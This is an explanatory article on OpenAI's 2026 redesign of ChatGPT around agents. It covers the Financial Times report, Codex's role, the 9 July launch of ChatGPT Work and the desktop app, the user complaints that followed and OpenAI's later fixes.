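# OpenAI's 2026 redesign of ChatGPT around AI agents

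## What the June 2026 report said

In June 2026, a newspaper published a detailed account of OpenAI's plan to rebuild ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in late 2022, around agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using files, apps or a web browser, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. The rebuilt product began to reach users about a month later, on 9 July, and in late September OpenAI added always-on agents that can start work without a request.

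On 7 June, the Financial Times published Cristina Criddle's report, *OpenAI plots biggest ChatGPT overhaul since launch*. Criddle wrote that OpenAI would turn ChatGPT into a "superapp" combining coding tools and agents, ahead of a stock market listing planned for the same year. The changes would start in the "coming weeks", appearing first on ChatGPT's website and in its mobile apps, where they would push users towards coding, image generation and outside companies' services.

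The sourcing varied by claim. Criddle cited more than a dozen current and former employees for the reorganisation behind the redesign, attributed the details of the new interface to "people familiar with the plans", and gave no source for the timetable. Thibault Sottiaux, who used to run OpenAI's coding product and now leads its core product and platform, spoke on the record about the eventual goal of a personal agent that would help people "across everything in your life", and that they could reach by phone, by computer or by voice in the car. Sottiaux's quoted remarks did not cover prompts, partner apps or dates.

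Reuters covered the story the same day in *OpenAI plans ChatGPT 'superapp' overhaul ahead of listing, FT reports* (2026), writing that it could not immediately verify the report and that OpenAI had not immediately responded to its questions. That is common with a scoop, and it is less worrying here because OpenAI had already publicly confirmed much of the plan.

### Agents, models and Codex

Goria (2026), in *OpenAI readies 'superapp' pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*, described the starting point as a "standard question-and-answer chatbot". Someone who asks such a chatbot about a week in Lisbon gets text, perhaps a good itinerary, and still has to make the bookings. An agent given the same request could search for flights, check them against the person's calendar, fill in the airline's form and pay, using the result of each step to choose the next. Criddle gave booking travel and organising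 calendars as examples of what agents do. Two weeks later, in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's new 'super app' boss hopes to persuade users and potential IPO*, Sottiaux gave a wider range of examples, describing one agent that could answer a quick question, plan and book a complex trip, or build a custom app to help a child learn trigonometry.

Both kinds of product run on a model, the trained program that takes in text or images and produces a response. The product is everything OpenAI builds around the model, including the app, the tools the model can use and the price. OpenAI can replace the model and keep the product, which is roughly what happened with Codex, its coding agent. Codex launched in 2025 on a model called codex-1. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI extends Codex with productivity tools for nontechnical users* (2026), codex-1 was a programming-optimised version of o3, an OpenAI model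 built to reason through problems. By July 2026 a newer model, GPT-5.6, powered Codex's ability to operate a computer, and the app was still called Codex.

OpenAI chose Codex, which began as a tool for programmers, as the engine of the new ChatGPT. *Your Robot Dev Team*, an account of the 2025 launch, compared it to a team of virtual coworkers in the cloud, with agents that wrote code, ran tests and fixed bugs in parallel. The same process of reading files, making a change, running something, checking the result and trying again is useful well outside programming. OpenAI's product announcement of 2 June, *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026), described bankers preparing pitch materials with Codex and sales staff updating customer records. Users could also ask Codex for a web page before a customer review, and it would include the product updates, open questions and next steps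 for that account. Making the page may still involve code, but the user never has to read it. Sottiaux told Nolan that Codex had become very general and "is not specific to code anymore".

A token is a unit of text, often a word or a piece of one, that a model reads or writes, and companies commonly charge for the use of a model by the token. According to *Your Robot Dev Team*, in 2025 OpenAI charged software developers $1.50 for every million tokens that a small Codex model read and $6.00 for every million it wrote. At those prices, a chatbot that reads a question of 200 tokens and writes an answer of 500 costs about a third of a cent. An agent that reads 200,000 tokens of files and web pages during a task and writes 20,000 costs 42 cents, more than a hundred times as much. The token counts are invented and the prices are old, but the gap explains why a company might treat agents as a different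 business from chat.

### Two meanings of "super-app"

The usual model for a super-app is WeChat, the Chinese messaging app in which people also pay bills, order food, hail taxis and shop. OpenAI has used the term in two ways, which the French newsletter Cafetech distinguishes in *La super-app qui doit remplacer ChatGPT*. In autumn 2025 the company was following WeChat fairly closely. It opened ChatGPT to small apps from other businesses, with Spotify, Booking and Expedia among the first partners, hoping to make the chatbot a central entry point to people's digital lives. Cafetech judged that this vision never really took shape. The super-app of 2026 instead combined ChatGPT's conversational interface with coding tools and agents.

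Sottiaux made much the same distinction in the interview with Nolan. Sottiaux played down the comparison with WeChat and Alipay and described a "personal AGI", a single interface that becomes more capable and better fitted to its user over time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do.) WeChat users pick a service and operate it themselves, while in Sottiaux's version they state what they want and supervise an agent that operates the services. The number of services in one app, which makes WeChat a super-app, becomes almost secondary.

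### Prompts first, then no prompts

Criddle's report contained a bit of both meanings, and set them in order.

OpenAI would first add suggestions and features to ChatGPT's interface that directed people to coding tools, image generation and apps from partners such as Canva, a design service, and Booking.com, a travel site. Someone who had only asked ChatGPT questions would see that it could also make a poster or look for a hotel, and would see how to start.

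On-screen suggestions were clearly needed, because few of the existing partner apps were easy to find. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026), published on 30 March, app makers described a sluggish first six months. ChatGPT had more than 300 integrations by then, but OpenAI had left them hidden away, and the partner companies were limiting what their apps could do inside it. The suggestions address the apps' visibility but do little about the partners' restrictions. If a travel company doesn't want customers to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT, a more prominent button will only bring more people to the point where the app stops being useful.

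OpenAI intended to remove the prompts later. Criddle wrote that the company was betting its models would learn to understand automatically what users wanted. A person would type or say a request, and the model would determine whether it called for a written answer, a picture, software or a long task across several apps. Users wouldn't need to know that Codex existed to use it. In the same report, Alex Embiricos, OpenAI's head of enterprise product, predicted that once AGI arrives there will probably be "a single entity that I can talk to that can do whatever I need."

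"Betting" seems the right word, because a menu, though clumsy, settles what the user is asking for before any work begins. Without one, the model has to infer it from a sentence. "Sort out my expenses for March" could be a request for advice on laying out a spreadsheet, or an instruction to go through a mailbox, collect the receipts and file a claim. If the model gives advice when the user wanted the task done, the user loses a minute, but the opposite mistake could set an agent to work in the accounts of someone who only wanted a tip. Criddle gave no date for removing the prompts beyond "over time", and that part of the plan depended on how well future models would perform, which OpenAI could not schedule as it could a new button.

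### What was already public

The technology commentator M.G. Siegler wrote that the report contained little that readers did not already know about the sprint towards a super-app, and the dates mostly support this. His piece, *Chat is dead*, is named after a remark that a senior OpenAI employee had made to the Financial Times.

OpenAI had confirmed the basic idea in March. Reuters' *OpenAI to Combine ChatGPT, Codex and Browser into One Superapp* (2026), dated 19 March, reported that the company had acknowledged a Wall Street Journal story that it would combine ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser in one desktop application. On 31 March, announcing a funding round, OpenAI (2026) promised a "unified AI superapp" with an "agent-first experience". On 8 April, the company's chief revenue officer repeated the promise to business customers in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026), describing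 one place where employees would work with agents throughout the day.

The plan to do without menus had also appeared earlier. The March announcement said users want a single system that can "understand intent". A few days later, Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan*, quoted Embiricos on how OpenAI hoped to bring the Codex agent to ChatGPT's users without making them learn anything new. "No modes for us," Embiricos said. "That is the goal." An executive's on-the-record comments two months earlier therefore support the second stage of the plan Criddle reported, for which the Financial Times does not directly cite a named source.

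The merger was in the news in the week before the report, and its rough timing was public by 7 June. Morelli wrote in *OpenAI is putting Codex in every ChatGPT app, with six business plugins* that OpenAI had said on 2 June that it would bring Codex to the ChatGPT app everywhere within the next few weeks. This claim calls for some caution because Morelli writes for a small site and OpenAI did not mention the merger in its own product announcement that day. But the next day The Information, a technology news publication, ran an article on OpenAI's decision to combine Codex and ChatGPT, and its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo previewed the merger on the publication's daily programme.

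Criddle mostly added details of how OpenAI would bring the redesign to users. The plan that OpenAI confirmed in March was for a desktop application, which people have to install. Criddle reported that the overhaul would appear first on the website and in the mobile apps, where it would reach people who had never looked for an agent. OpenAI would use on-screen suggestions to move those people towards other products, and intended to remove the suggestions later. That sequence also seems to have been new, though Embiricos had already described its intended outcome. Criddle also combined scattered statements from the spring with accounts from many employees, which made it harder to read the super-app as a slogan for investors.

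Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, took a harsher view of the repetition and complained that OpenAI kept promising the same launch. Zitron has a point about the number of announcements. OpenAI confirmed the super-app in March, advertised it again that month and presented it to business customers in April, all before the Financial Times described it as still to come. It is less clear whether these were all the same launch, because the product grew from a desktop application into a change to ChatGPT everywhere. The two statements that OpenAI published itself in the spring, the funding announcement and Dresser's note, gave no date, so neither set a deadline that OpenAI could miss.

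The first version arrived on 9 July, a little under five weeks after the report, so the report's "coming weeks" was about right. *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp*, in Big Technology, called it "long-promised" and quoted Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the Codex and ChatGPT app at OpenAI, describing it as only "the start of the superapp". It still had modes, unlike the product Embiricos had talked about in the spring. The picture of the new desktop app in OpenAI's launch post shows a menu for choosing between Work, the new mode for office tasks, and Codex.

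## Why OpenAI turned from chat to agents

OpenAI first tried to get ChatGPT users to adopt agents in 2025, but mostly failed. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had predicted that agents would join the workforce that year and change how much companies could produce. But OpenAI's two general-purpose agents, Operator and ChatGPT Agent, kept few users. By the time the company tried again, Codex had succeeded where those two had not, and Anthropic, a rival AI company, was winning business customers with its own agents.

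### The agents of 2025

Operator could browse websites, fill in forms and complete tasks for its user. It made mistakes when given a lot of freedom, so it often had to work in a "sandbox", a closed environment that limits what a program can affect. In June 2026, Sottiaux told Nolan that Operator "was early" and that the models weren't ready. Sottiaux argued that newer models could handle many more tools, understand ambiguous requests and work with wider permissions, because they followed users' intentions more accurately.

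That explanation is convenient for someone about to launch a successor, since it means the idea was right all along. ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, also struggled to attract and keep users. According to The Information, it peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch, about 11% of the people then paying for ChatGPT. But 680 million people used ChatGPT each week, mostly for free, so the agent reached only about 0.6% of them. One of OpenAI's internal goals was 10%. Within months, the agent had fewer than one million paying weekly users, and OpenAI had halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion.

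A person familiar with the effort told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* added that some users had never noticed the agent, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. The name was also a problem because OpenAI was already calling another ChatGPT feature, Deep Research, an agent.

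Better models can fix an agent's slowness and errors, but they do less for users who can't think of a task for an agent that can do almost anything. OpenAI first responded with narrower tools that had an obvious use, such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. The Decoder thought the company was ready to drop the general agent. Within months, however, OpenAI was planning a more general one, and the main reason seems to be the success of Codex.

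### Codex and the competition from Anthropic

OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex in February 2026. By 8 April, Dresser was reporting that Codex had three million weekly users and had grown more than fivefold since the start of the year. By early June, it had more than five million. About a fifth of these users were not developers, and that group was growing three times as fast as developers were, according to company figures in *OpenAI：Chat已死*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

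Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, admitted in an April interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the Codex app was hard to use for anyone who wasn't a software engineer. Setting it up could produce errors that a developer could fix but that would stop anyone else. Even so, people who had never programmed were building websites with it, and a member of OpenAI's communications team had connected it to Slack and email to sort through feedback. ChatGPT Agent had been much easier to reach, but its users gradually stopped using it. People struggled through Codex's setup, which is decent evidence that they wanted what it did. But Brockman described them as "very motivated", and hundreds of millions of casual ChatGPT users may not be.

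Brockman also said that one part of the Codex app was useful outside programming, a general "harness" separate from the agent that knew how to write software. A harness is the software around a model that gives it information, lets it use tools and returns the results to it for the next step. OpenAI had built several slightly different harnesses for its products and now intended to keep one.

Anthropic had turned to agents earlier, selling Claude Code for programmers and Cowork, a similar product, for office tasks. Brockman said that OpenAI's models had always had the best results in programming competitions, but that the company had neglected the "last mile of usability". Unlike a competition problem, a real company's code is old and messy, and the people working on it interrupt and change their minds. OpenAI assigned a team to these gaps around mid-2025, and by April 2026 Brockman considered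 the company "caught up".

Nolan cited an index from Ramp, which tracks what thousands of companies spend. In May 2026 it showed that 34.4% of US businesses paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3% for OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had led. Nolan credited Claude Code with most of the change. The lead is small, and the index doesn't measure how much each business spent. OpenAI had settled on the super-app two months earlier, so the lead can't have prompted that decision, but it suggests that the company's leaders had been right to worry.

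### The March memo and the end of Sora

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees at a company-wide meeting that they had to avoid "side quests" while Anthropic was doing so well with business and coding customers. MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser* summarises the Wall Street Journal's report of the meeting. In a memo quoted in DesignRush's *OpenAI's 'Superapp' For Desktop*, Simo wrote that OpenAI had been "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks" (a stack is the layers of software beneath a product), and that this fragmentation had slowed the company down and hurt quality.

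OpenAI's remedy was to merge ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas, a plan it confirmed that month. It would first extend the Codex app to tasks other than coding, then add ChatGPT and Atlas. The coding agent was therefore the foundation, even though the chatbot was far more popular.

OpenAI's announcement of 31 March also gave a commercial reason. It called the merger "a distribution and deployment strategy" and described the company's consumer audience as the "front door for enterprise usage" (quoted in Evans, 2026, *Has OpenAI Killed Its 'AI Superapp'?*). Dresser explained the reasoning a week later. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, so a company that bought OpenAI's agents would be giving its staff a product they already partly knew. Anthropic had the stronger product for businesses but a much smaller audience.

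In April, OpenAI discontinued Sora, its video generator and the best-known product cut in the shift to agents. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company had limited computing power and that he wanted to use it for a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems. There wasn't enough even for those two. Sora's models also belonged to what Brockman called a different branch of the "tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT and Codex, so work on one did little to improve the other.

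OpenAI's treatment of image generation supports this account. Image generation is consumer entertainment at least as much as video is, but OpenAI's image generator uses the GPT architecture, and the company kept investing in it. Brockman said research on Sora would also continue, for use in robotics.

### New managers and workspace agents

The management changes took about two months. At the beginning of April, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), Simo went on medical leave and Brockman temporarily took over the product organisation. In May he officially took charge of product strategy, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, and divided the work among four groups. Sottiaux, who had led Codex, received the core product and platform, including ChatGPT. Nick Turley moved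 from running ChatGPT to products for large businesses. Ashley Alexander took consumer areas such as health and shopping, and Vijaye Raji took infrastructure, advertising and growth. Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer, left during the same shake-up.

OpenAI put the head of a coding tool with a few million users in charge of ChatGPT, which has 900 million, which suggests that agents were a priority. In a memo quoted by AIChief, Brockman wrote that the aim was to "bring agents to ChatGPT scale".

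OpenAI was already selling businesses a first version of the idea. On 22 April it announced workspace agents in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). They ran on Codex in the cloud and succeeded GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users could customise for particular purposes. An employee described a job that the team did often, and ChatGPT built an agent for it by defining the steps, connecting the tools and testing the result. Colleagues could then use the agent in ChatGPT or Slack, or run it on a schedule. OpenAI's staff built one that collected figures every Friday, drew charts and sent the team a written summary. Teams could require an agent to ask permission before sensitive steps, such as sending an email.

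This design avoids the trouble with ChatGPT Agent. A team member who knows the work decides what the agent is for, and everyone else gets a tool with a name and a purpose, such as "Weekly Metrics Reporter". A manager at Rippling, a business software company, said in OpenAI's announcement that one agent now did research that previously took its sales staff five or six hours a week. OpenAI chose this testimonial, but it describes a use that people could recognise at once. The design is harder to apply to ordinary ChatGPT users, who have no colleague to set up the agent and may have no weekly process worth handing over.

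### "Chat is dead"

The remark "Chat is dead" came to stand for OpenAI's whole change of direction. In the passage that Siegler reproduces, the Financial Times attributed it only to "one senior OpenAI employee". Two headlines attributed it to the company: The Decoder's *OpenAI says "chat is dead" and plans to rebuild ChatGPT* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Declares Chat Dead in Shift to Super App*. On social media, the headline for The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI plans to overhaul ChatGPT into 'super app' in upcoming update* became "ChatGPT is dead", although OpenAI was about to expand the product. The Financial Times also described a growing conviction inside the company that the future lay with agents, which is a weaker claim than that chat is dead.

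The remark could mean that chat is a poor way to hand over work, that chat earns too little, or that people will stop chatting. Most of the arguments that followed are relevant to only one or two of these claims.

The strongest argument is that chat is a poor way to hand over work, since the user still has to act on the chatbot's answer. OpenAI argued in its March announcement that, as models improve, "the limiting factor shifts from intelligence to usability", and the non-programmers who struggled through Codex's setup are some evidence for that. Sottiaux went further in October on Lenny's Podcast, a technology interview show. According to nextbigwhat's summary, *OpenAI’s head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken* (2026), Sottiaux predicted that agents would perform most actions on the internet and learn people's goals without manual setup.

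Even if Sottiaux is right about that, it doesn't follow that people will stop chatting. A single request for a hotel might lead an agent to open forty web pages, so agents could easily account for most of what happens online while their users type as much as ever. OpenAI's own executives mostly describe a future with plenty of conversation. Embiricos predicted a single assistant "that I can talk to", and Brockman told Kantrowitz that chat would "become your personal assistant". Both predictions support the claim about handing over work but count against the idea that people will stop chatting.

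The claim about money is harder to judge. Gizmodo's *‘Chat Is Dead’* (2026) pointed out that agents and coding tools bring in more revenue, particularly when an employer pays for every token its staff use. Most people who chat pay nothing. But Dresser wrote in April that business customers provided a little over 40% of OpenAI's revenue and would catch up with consumers by the end of the year, so consumers were still bringing in more. Chat may earn substantial revenue overall but still too little per user, or too little for a company with OpenAI's costs.

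The publisher and blogger John Battelle saw a conflict between abandoning chat and OpenAI's advertising plans. In *Wait, Chat Is Dead?* (2026), he recalled that OpenAI had claimed only two months earlier that its advertising revenue would pass $100 billion, with most of the advertisements expected to appear in the chatbot. Battelle doubted that anyone would want a personal agent that served an advertiser's interests, and expected people to prefer a subscription. OpenAI's advertising trial had passed $100 million in annualised revenue within weeks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Explosive Growth Fuels Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round*, but that revenue would still have to grow a thousandfold to meet the forecast. Still, if OpenAI believed its forecast, it could hardly think that chat had no commercial future.

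The critics cared most about whether people will stop chatting. Siegler thought it would be "wild" for OpenAI to give up the chatbot market, especially with Google's Gemini at 900 million monthly users, and worried that a super-app would make it less clear what ChatGPT was, but accepted the commercial pressure and wrote that something had to change. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, was blunter. In a 17 July post that mainly attacked the new Mac app, Gruber argued that ChatGPT had a billion users, and Codex only a few million, because ChatGPT was simple and rested on "a single coherent concept: chat."

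The comparison is a little unfair because ChatGPT had a head start of more than two years and anyone could use it free, while Codex began as a tool for programmers. A huge gap was likely whatever people thought of chat. ChatGPT Agent is better evidence for Gruber's view. It was available in the popular app to people who were already paying, and most of those who tried it stopped using it. Gruber did not dispute that agents are good at doing work, and called Codex "clearly capable of amazing things". Gruber objected to making everyone go through a complicated product to reach a simple one. That objection doesn't address the claim about handing over work and has little to do with revenue, but it gives a good reason to doubt that people want to stop chatting.

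OpenAI still kept working on chat. On 23 November 2026, MacRumors reported that the company was releasing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol made for ChatGPT's Chat tab and adjusted for everyday conversation.

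## The redesigned app and how users received it

OpenAI launched the redesigned ChatGPT on 9 July 2026 and rearranged part of it a week later after users complained. The main additions were a new desktop app for Mac and Windows and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks such as researching a market and turning the findings into slides. The desktop app, which drew most of the complaints, combined Work with Codex and with Chat, OpenAI's name for the ordinary question-and-answer mode.

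### The launch on 9 July

Work reached subscribers in stages on the web and in the mobile apps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers would get it first, and Plus and Business subscribers would follow over the next few days. Users on the free plan or the low-cost Go plan did not get it on the web or in the mobile apps. Enterprise and Edu administrators had two weeks to preview it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Work stayed off by default during that time, then turned on automatically unless they opted out.

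OpenAI offered Chat, Work and Codex to everyone who installed the new desktop app, including free users, who could therefore give the agent a task on a laptop but not on a phone. On the desktop, Work could also use the files and apps on the user's computer, with permission, and the app had a built-in web browser.

ChatGPT Work ran on GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI released the same day. The company had announced the models at the end of June, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work agent, GPT-5.6 models now available*, but they reached the public only after "a limited preview period", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's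 request.

Work ran on GPT-5.6, so OpenAI could not have launched it to the public in this form while it was keeping the model from most customers. It is less clear whether those limits delayed the launch, because OpenAI could presumably have launched earlier with GPT-5.5, and the app may not have been ready. The state of the desktop version on 9 July suggests that it needed more time.

### Moving from Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas

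The move was easiest for programmers who already had the Codex app. A normal update turned it into the new ChatGPT app, and their existing chats and projects should have stayed in place. According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, the app opened in Codex for these users, who could keep that setting and choose the Codex icon. Apart from the new name, the main difference was the size. TidBITS, a publication that covers Apple products, reported in *OpenAI Shuffles ChatGPT Apps, Kills Atlas Browser, Improves Voice* that the Codex app was 723.7 MB and its replacement was 1.45 GB. It guessed that code from OpenAI's Atlas browser accounted for much of the increase.

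The switch was less predictable for users of the ChatGPT desktop app. A prompt in the app invited them to download the new one and sign in with the same account. The old app might or might not then remain on the computer under the name ChatGPT Classic. OpenAI said only that the new app "may install alongside your current app".

When TidBITS tested this on two Macs, ChatGPT Classic appeared on one, but macOS identified it as malware, refused to open it and moved it to the Trash. The reviewer copied it to the other Mac, where it became the new app the first time it ran and set off the malware warnings again the second time. A reader replied that their copy had also ended up in the Trash but worked once they moved it back. In TechRadar's *‘Christ almighty, this is so bad’*, Alex Blake, who had backed up the old app, reported that Classic was missing after the update on a Mac, though Windows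 users could get it from the Microsoft Store.

OpenAI told users who had managed to keep Classic that they did not have to migrate at launch and that the old app would continue to receive new models, bug fixes and security patches.

Atlas users had no such choice. OpenAI had released the browser, with ChatGPT in a sidebar and an agent that could click through pages, in October 2025. On 9 July 2026 it announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* reported that James Sun of OpenAI called this the "current targeted date", and the release notes up to the end of October mention no postponement.

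Atlas users kept their ChatGPT conversations because OpenAI stored them separately from their browser data. They could export their passwords and cookies to the new ChatGPT app and their bookmarks to Google's Chrome, but had to save anything they wanted from their open tabs and browsing history by hand. In place of Atlas, OpenAI suggested the ChatGPT app for heavier work with the agent and a Chrome extension for help while browsing. TidBITS's reviewer had a small success with Atlas's agent but never found Atlas a good enough browser to switch to, and other users probably felt the same way.

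### What annoyed people

In the first version of the desktop app, a switch at the top left let users choose between Work and Codex, but not Chat. TidBITS described Chat as an overlay that floated above the other two modes. It asked why OpenAI had not made Chat the default, since every ChatGPT user chats, about five million people used Codex, and nobody yet used Work. The reason is probably that OpenAI built the new app by adding to Codex, as it had planned in March. The layout had barely changed for programmers, but for everyone else the main feature, Chat, was in a different place.

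Blake complained in TechRadar that the new sidebar showed only the five most recent chats and put the rest behind a "See All" button, though it had room for scheduled tasks and plugins (connections to other services). The old sidebar had kept past conversations in view. Custom GPTs were missing, and so were Blake's Projects, the folders in which ChatGPT users keep related conversations. Blake had been using them to organise material about a small-claims case, and now had to look for it in one long list.

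A long-standing Mac user made similar complaints on OpenAI's forum, in *Desktop app redesign removed chat history from the sidebar*. The new app showed this person's history in a slow pop-up window and displayed "No projects" in place of their projects. The user also complained that Work on the desktop could change files on their computer but began with no knowledge of earlier conversations, while the website had the conversations but could not reach the files. The user claimed not to use or need Work, which seems inconsistent with wanting it to edit files. The criticism still matters, because an agent for office tasks needs to know what its user has been working on.

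The names and icons also caused confusion. OpenAI had renamed the Codex app ChatGPT and given the old ChatGPT app a new name, and the two now had nearly identical icons. In *The Latest ChatGPT/Codex App Changes Are a Confusing, Unnecessary Mess*, another forum user, who had relied on the icons to tell the apps apart, described seeing a Codex icon change into a ChatGPT one and a "Work" option appear and then vanish. The user found the new Chat view "buggy, clunky" and unfinished. They accepted that combining the products could make sense, but thought Anthropic had done it more coherently in its Claude app. Siegler disagreed, calling Claude's Mac app "also sort of a mess", and thought OpenAI had copied it.

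Gruber objected to how OpenAI had built the app. Daring Fireball's *Today’s the Day OpenAI Fucked Up the ChatGPT Mac App* (2026), published on launch day, compared the old app, a 159 MB program written specifically for the Mac, with its Electron replacement of about 1.5 GB. Electron is a framework that lets developers use web technology to write most of a desktop app once and release it on several operating systems. Each app carries its own copy of a browser engine, which makes it large and often slower than a native program. Siegler, who is less strict than Gruber about how apps are built, also thought the change was for the worse, but accepted that Electron saves developers work. OpenAI benefited from that saving, and by mid-August it had a preview of the app running on Linux.

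These posts show what annoyed people, but not how many were annoyed. TechRadar's headline added that "users seem to hate it", but the article's evidence was Blake's own experience and a few Reddit comments. The forum post about names and icons had 11 likes. People who had no trouble with the update had little reason to write about it. However, moderators moved some replies to that post into an existing thread called "Where did my ChatGPT projects go?", so at least that problem affected more than a couple of people.

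There was also praise, though much of it was for things other than the desktop layout. Siegler thought the web version, where Work was a second tab beside the ordinary chat, was far better designed. TidBITS's reviewer liked the new voice mode, which OpenAI had released the day before, and found it useful in an hour-long conversation about an article. In its launch post, OpenAI quoted a marketing manager at Zapier, a software company, who had used Work to review thousands of sales leads a month and find where follow-ups were breaking down. OpenAI chose that example, but it suggests that some people with a clear task found the agent very useful.

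Readers of MacRumors' launch report were divided. The top comment, with 15 votes, came from someone who was "loving AI", while one from a reader who would rather keep it in a browser tab got nine. TidBITS's reviewer couldn't yet figure out what Work could do or how to use it. Confusion about what a general agent is for had also hurt ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and rearranging the sidebar would not fix that.

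### The update of 16 July

OpenAI responded quickly. Sottiaux, who had hosted the launch broadcast, wrote on X that there were things the company "didn't get totally quite right on the first try", and announced changes. According to the release notes, these were live for every plan on Mac and Windows on 16 July.

The new version had a switch between ChatGPT and Codex, and a second switch within ChatGPT between Chat and Work. Past conversations returned to the sidebar in a list called Recents, where users could sort and filter both Chat and Work conversations. Projects came back too, and users could start either kind of conversation inside one. A Work task opened in a Project could use the material there, which addressed much of the forum user's complaint that the agent knew nothing.

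OpenAI also made Work conversations that run on its servers available on every device, so someone could begin on a phone and continue at a desk. Conversations that use files on a particular computer stayed on that computer. In Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Starts Cleaning Up the Utter Mess It Made of ChatGPT* (2026), Gruber asked how OpenAI had released the app without access across devices. The question is fair, because the company had advertised the app as a way to keep work moving between devices.

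Codex did not change and kept its own view and history. Siegler was pleased that the app now opened with the familiar box for messaging ChatGPT and that Work had become a secondary tab, as on the web. But Siegler thought many of the smaller problems remained. A later comment in TidBITS's discussion called the new arrangement "better" but still confusing.

The speed of the update is better evidence of how much the complaints mattered than the number of likes on a forum post. OpenAI could see how people were using the app, and within a week it had fixed the things critics had listed. It did not change the size of the app or return to a native Mac program. Custom GPTs do not appear in the notes for 16 July either, and in September OpenAI announced that it planned to retire them and help users move to plugins.

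At the end of July, Brockman went further than Sottiaux had, agreeing in an interview with the technology journalist Joanna Stern that the desktop app was "kind of a mess" (9to5Mac, *OpenAI president admits new ChatGPT desktop app is ‘kind of a mess’*). The Chinese technology site 智东西 reported in *OpenAI总裁放出狠话* (2026) that Brockman called the layout a transitional stage towards an app with "zero tabs" and thought the Work tab might disappear into ChatGPT by the end of the year. He also said that Codex had grown from five million to ten million weekly users in the two weeks after the merger. That growth shows that the bad reviews did not keep people away, but not that they liked the layout, because OpenAI was by then steering everyone who used ChatGPT on a computer towards an app that contained Codex. The blogger Reece (2026) thought that removing the tab would help, because the app had too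 many overlapping modes.

### The layout now, and the end of Classic

The arrangement of 16 July has mostly lasted. A menu at the top left of the desktop app offers ChatGPT or Codex, and a switch at the top of the ChatGPT view offers Chat or Work. The web and phone versions offer only Chat and Work, but the mobile app can connect to Codex on the user's computer. Since 29 September, a service called Codex Cloud has also let people start coding tasks from the web or a phone.

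OpenAI has added a lot to the redesigned app since July. Users have been able to talk to Work and Codex in the desktop app since 23 July, and the Linux preview followed on 14 August. In late September, OpenAI introduced Space and dots. Space is an area for shared documents and files, and it replaces the old Library for subscribers who have it. Dots are always-on agents that users can set up in the desktop app or in a browser on a computer. By then the sidebar and the areas around it held Recents, Projects, Sites, Space, plugins and scheduled tasks, so the app is better organised than it was in July but not much simpler.

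Switching between Chat and Work also changes the models and abilities available to the user. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to Chat on 7 October, it did not change the models in Work and Codex. Since August, Chat has been able to search for restaurant tables through OpenTable, Resy and Yelp. Work does not include that search, so users need to know to look for a table in Chat, although Work might still be able to book one by opening a restaurant's website.

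Chat can now do some of what the agent does. Since 16 October, Pro subscribers who choose the GPT-6 Pro model in the Chat tab can have several agents work on parts of a task at the same time. The distinction OpenAI drew in July between Chat for quick questions and Work for finished work was already becoming less clear.

OpenAI is now preparing to merge the Chat and Work tabs. In early November, the company told users that it would test a single interface for both within weeks, starting with a small group, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT Classic应用将于2027年1月30日停用，OpenAI将合并Chat和Work标签页* (2026), a Chinese report based on 9to5Mac's. Brockman's end-of-year target looks tight, since OpenAI was still releasing a model specifically for Chat in late November.

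ChatGPT Classic still works, but people who opened it on a Mac or PC in early November saw a banner announcing that it would close on 30 January 2027 (Loupia, 2026, *ChatGPT Classic va disparaître au profit de la nouvelle application d’OpenAI*). OpenAI promised that all their past conversations would be in the new app.

By then Classic had not received a new model in a while, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT Classic app getting killed off, in favor of desktop app* (2026), although OpenAI had said in July that it would keep getting them. According to 凤凰网, it had also become less reliable as OpenAI tied its newer models more closely to features that only the new app had, such as a choice of how much reasoning the model does. People who kept Classic to avoid the redesign will have had a little under seven months of extra use from it, with worsening reliability for some of them.

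### The June report and the product

OpenAI combined a chatbot, a coding tool and a general agent in one app, which had been Criddle's central prediction in the Financial Times. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, called it the company's "long-awaited super app". According to MacTechNews' *OpenAI-Präsident gesteht Probleme mit neuer ChatGPT-App ein*, Brockman thought that label described the app's functions well enough, but he disliked it and preferred to talk about a new kind of interface to the computer as a whole.

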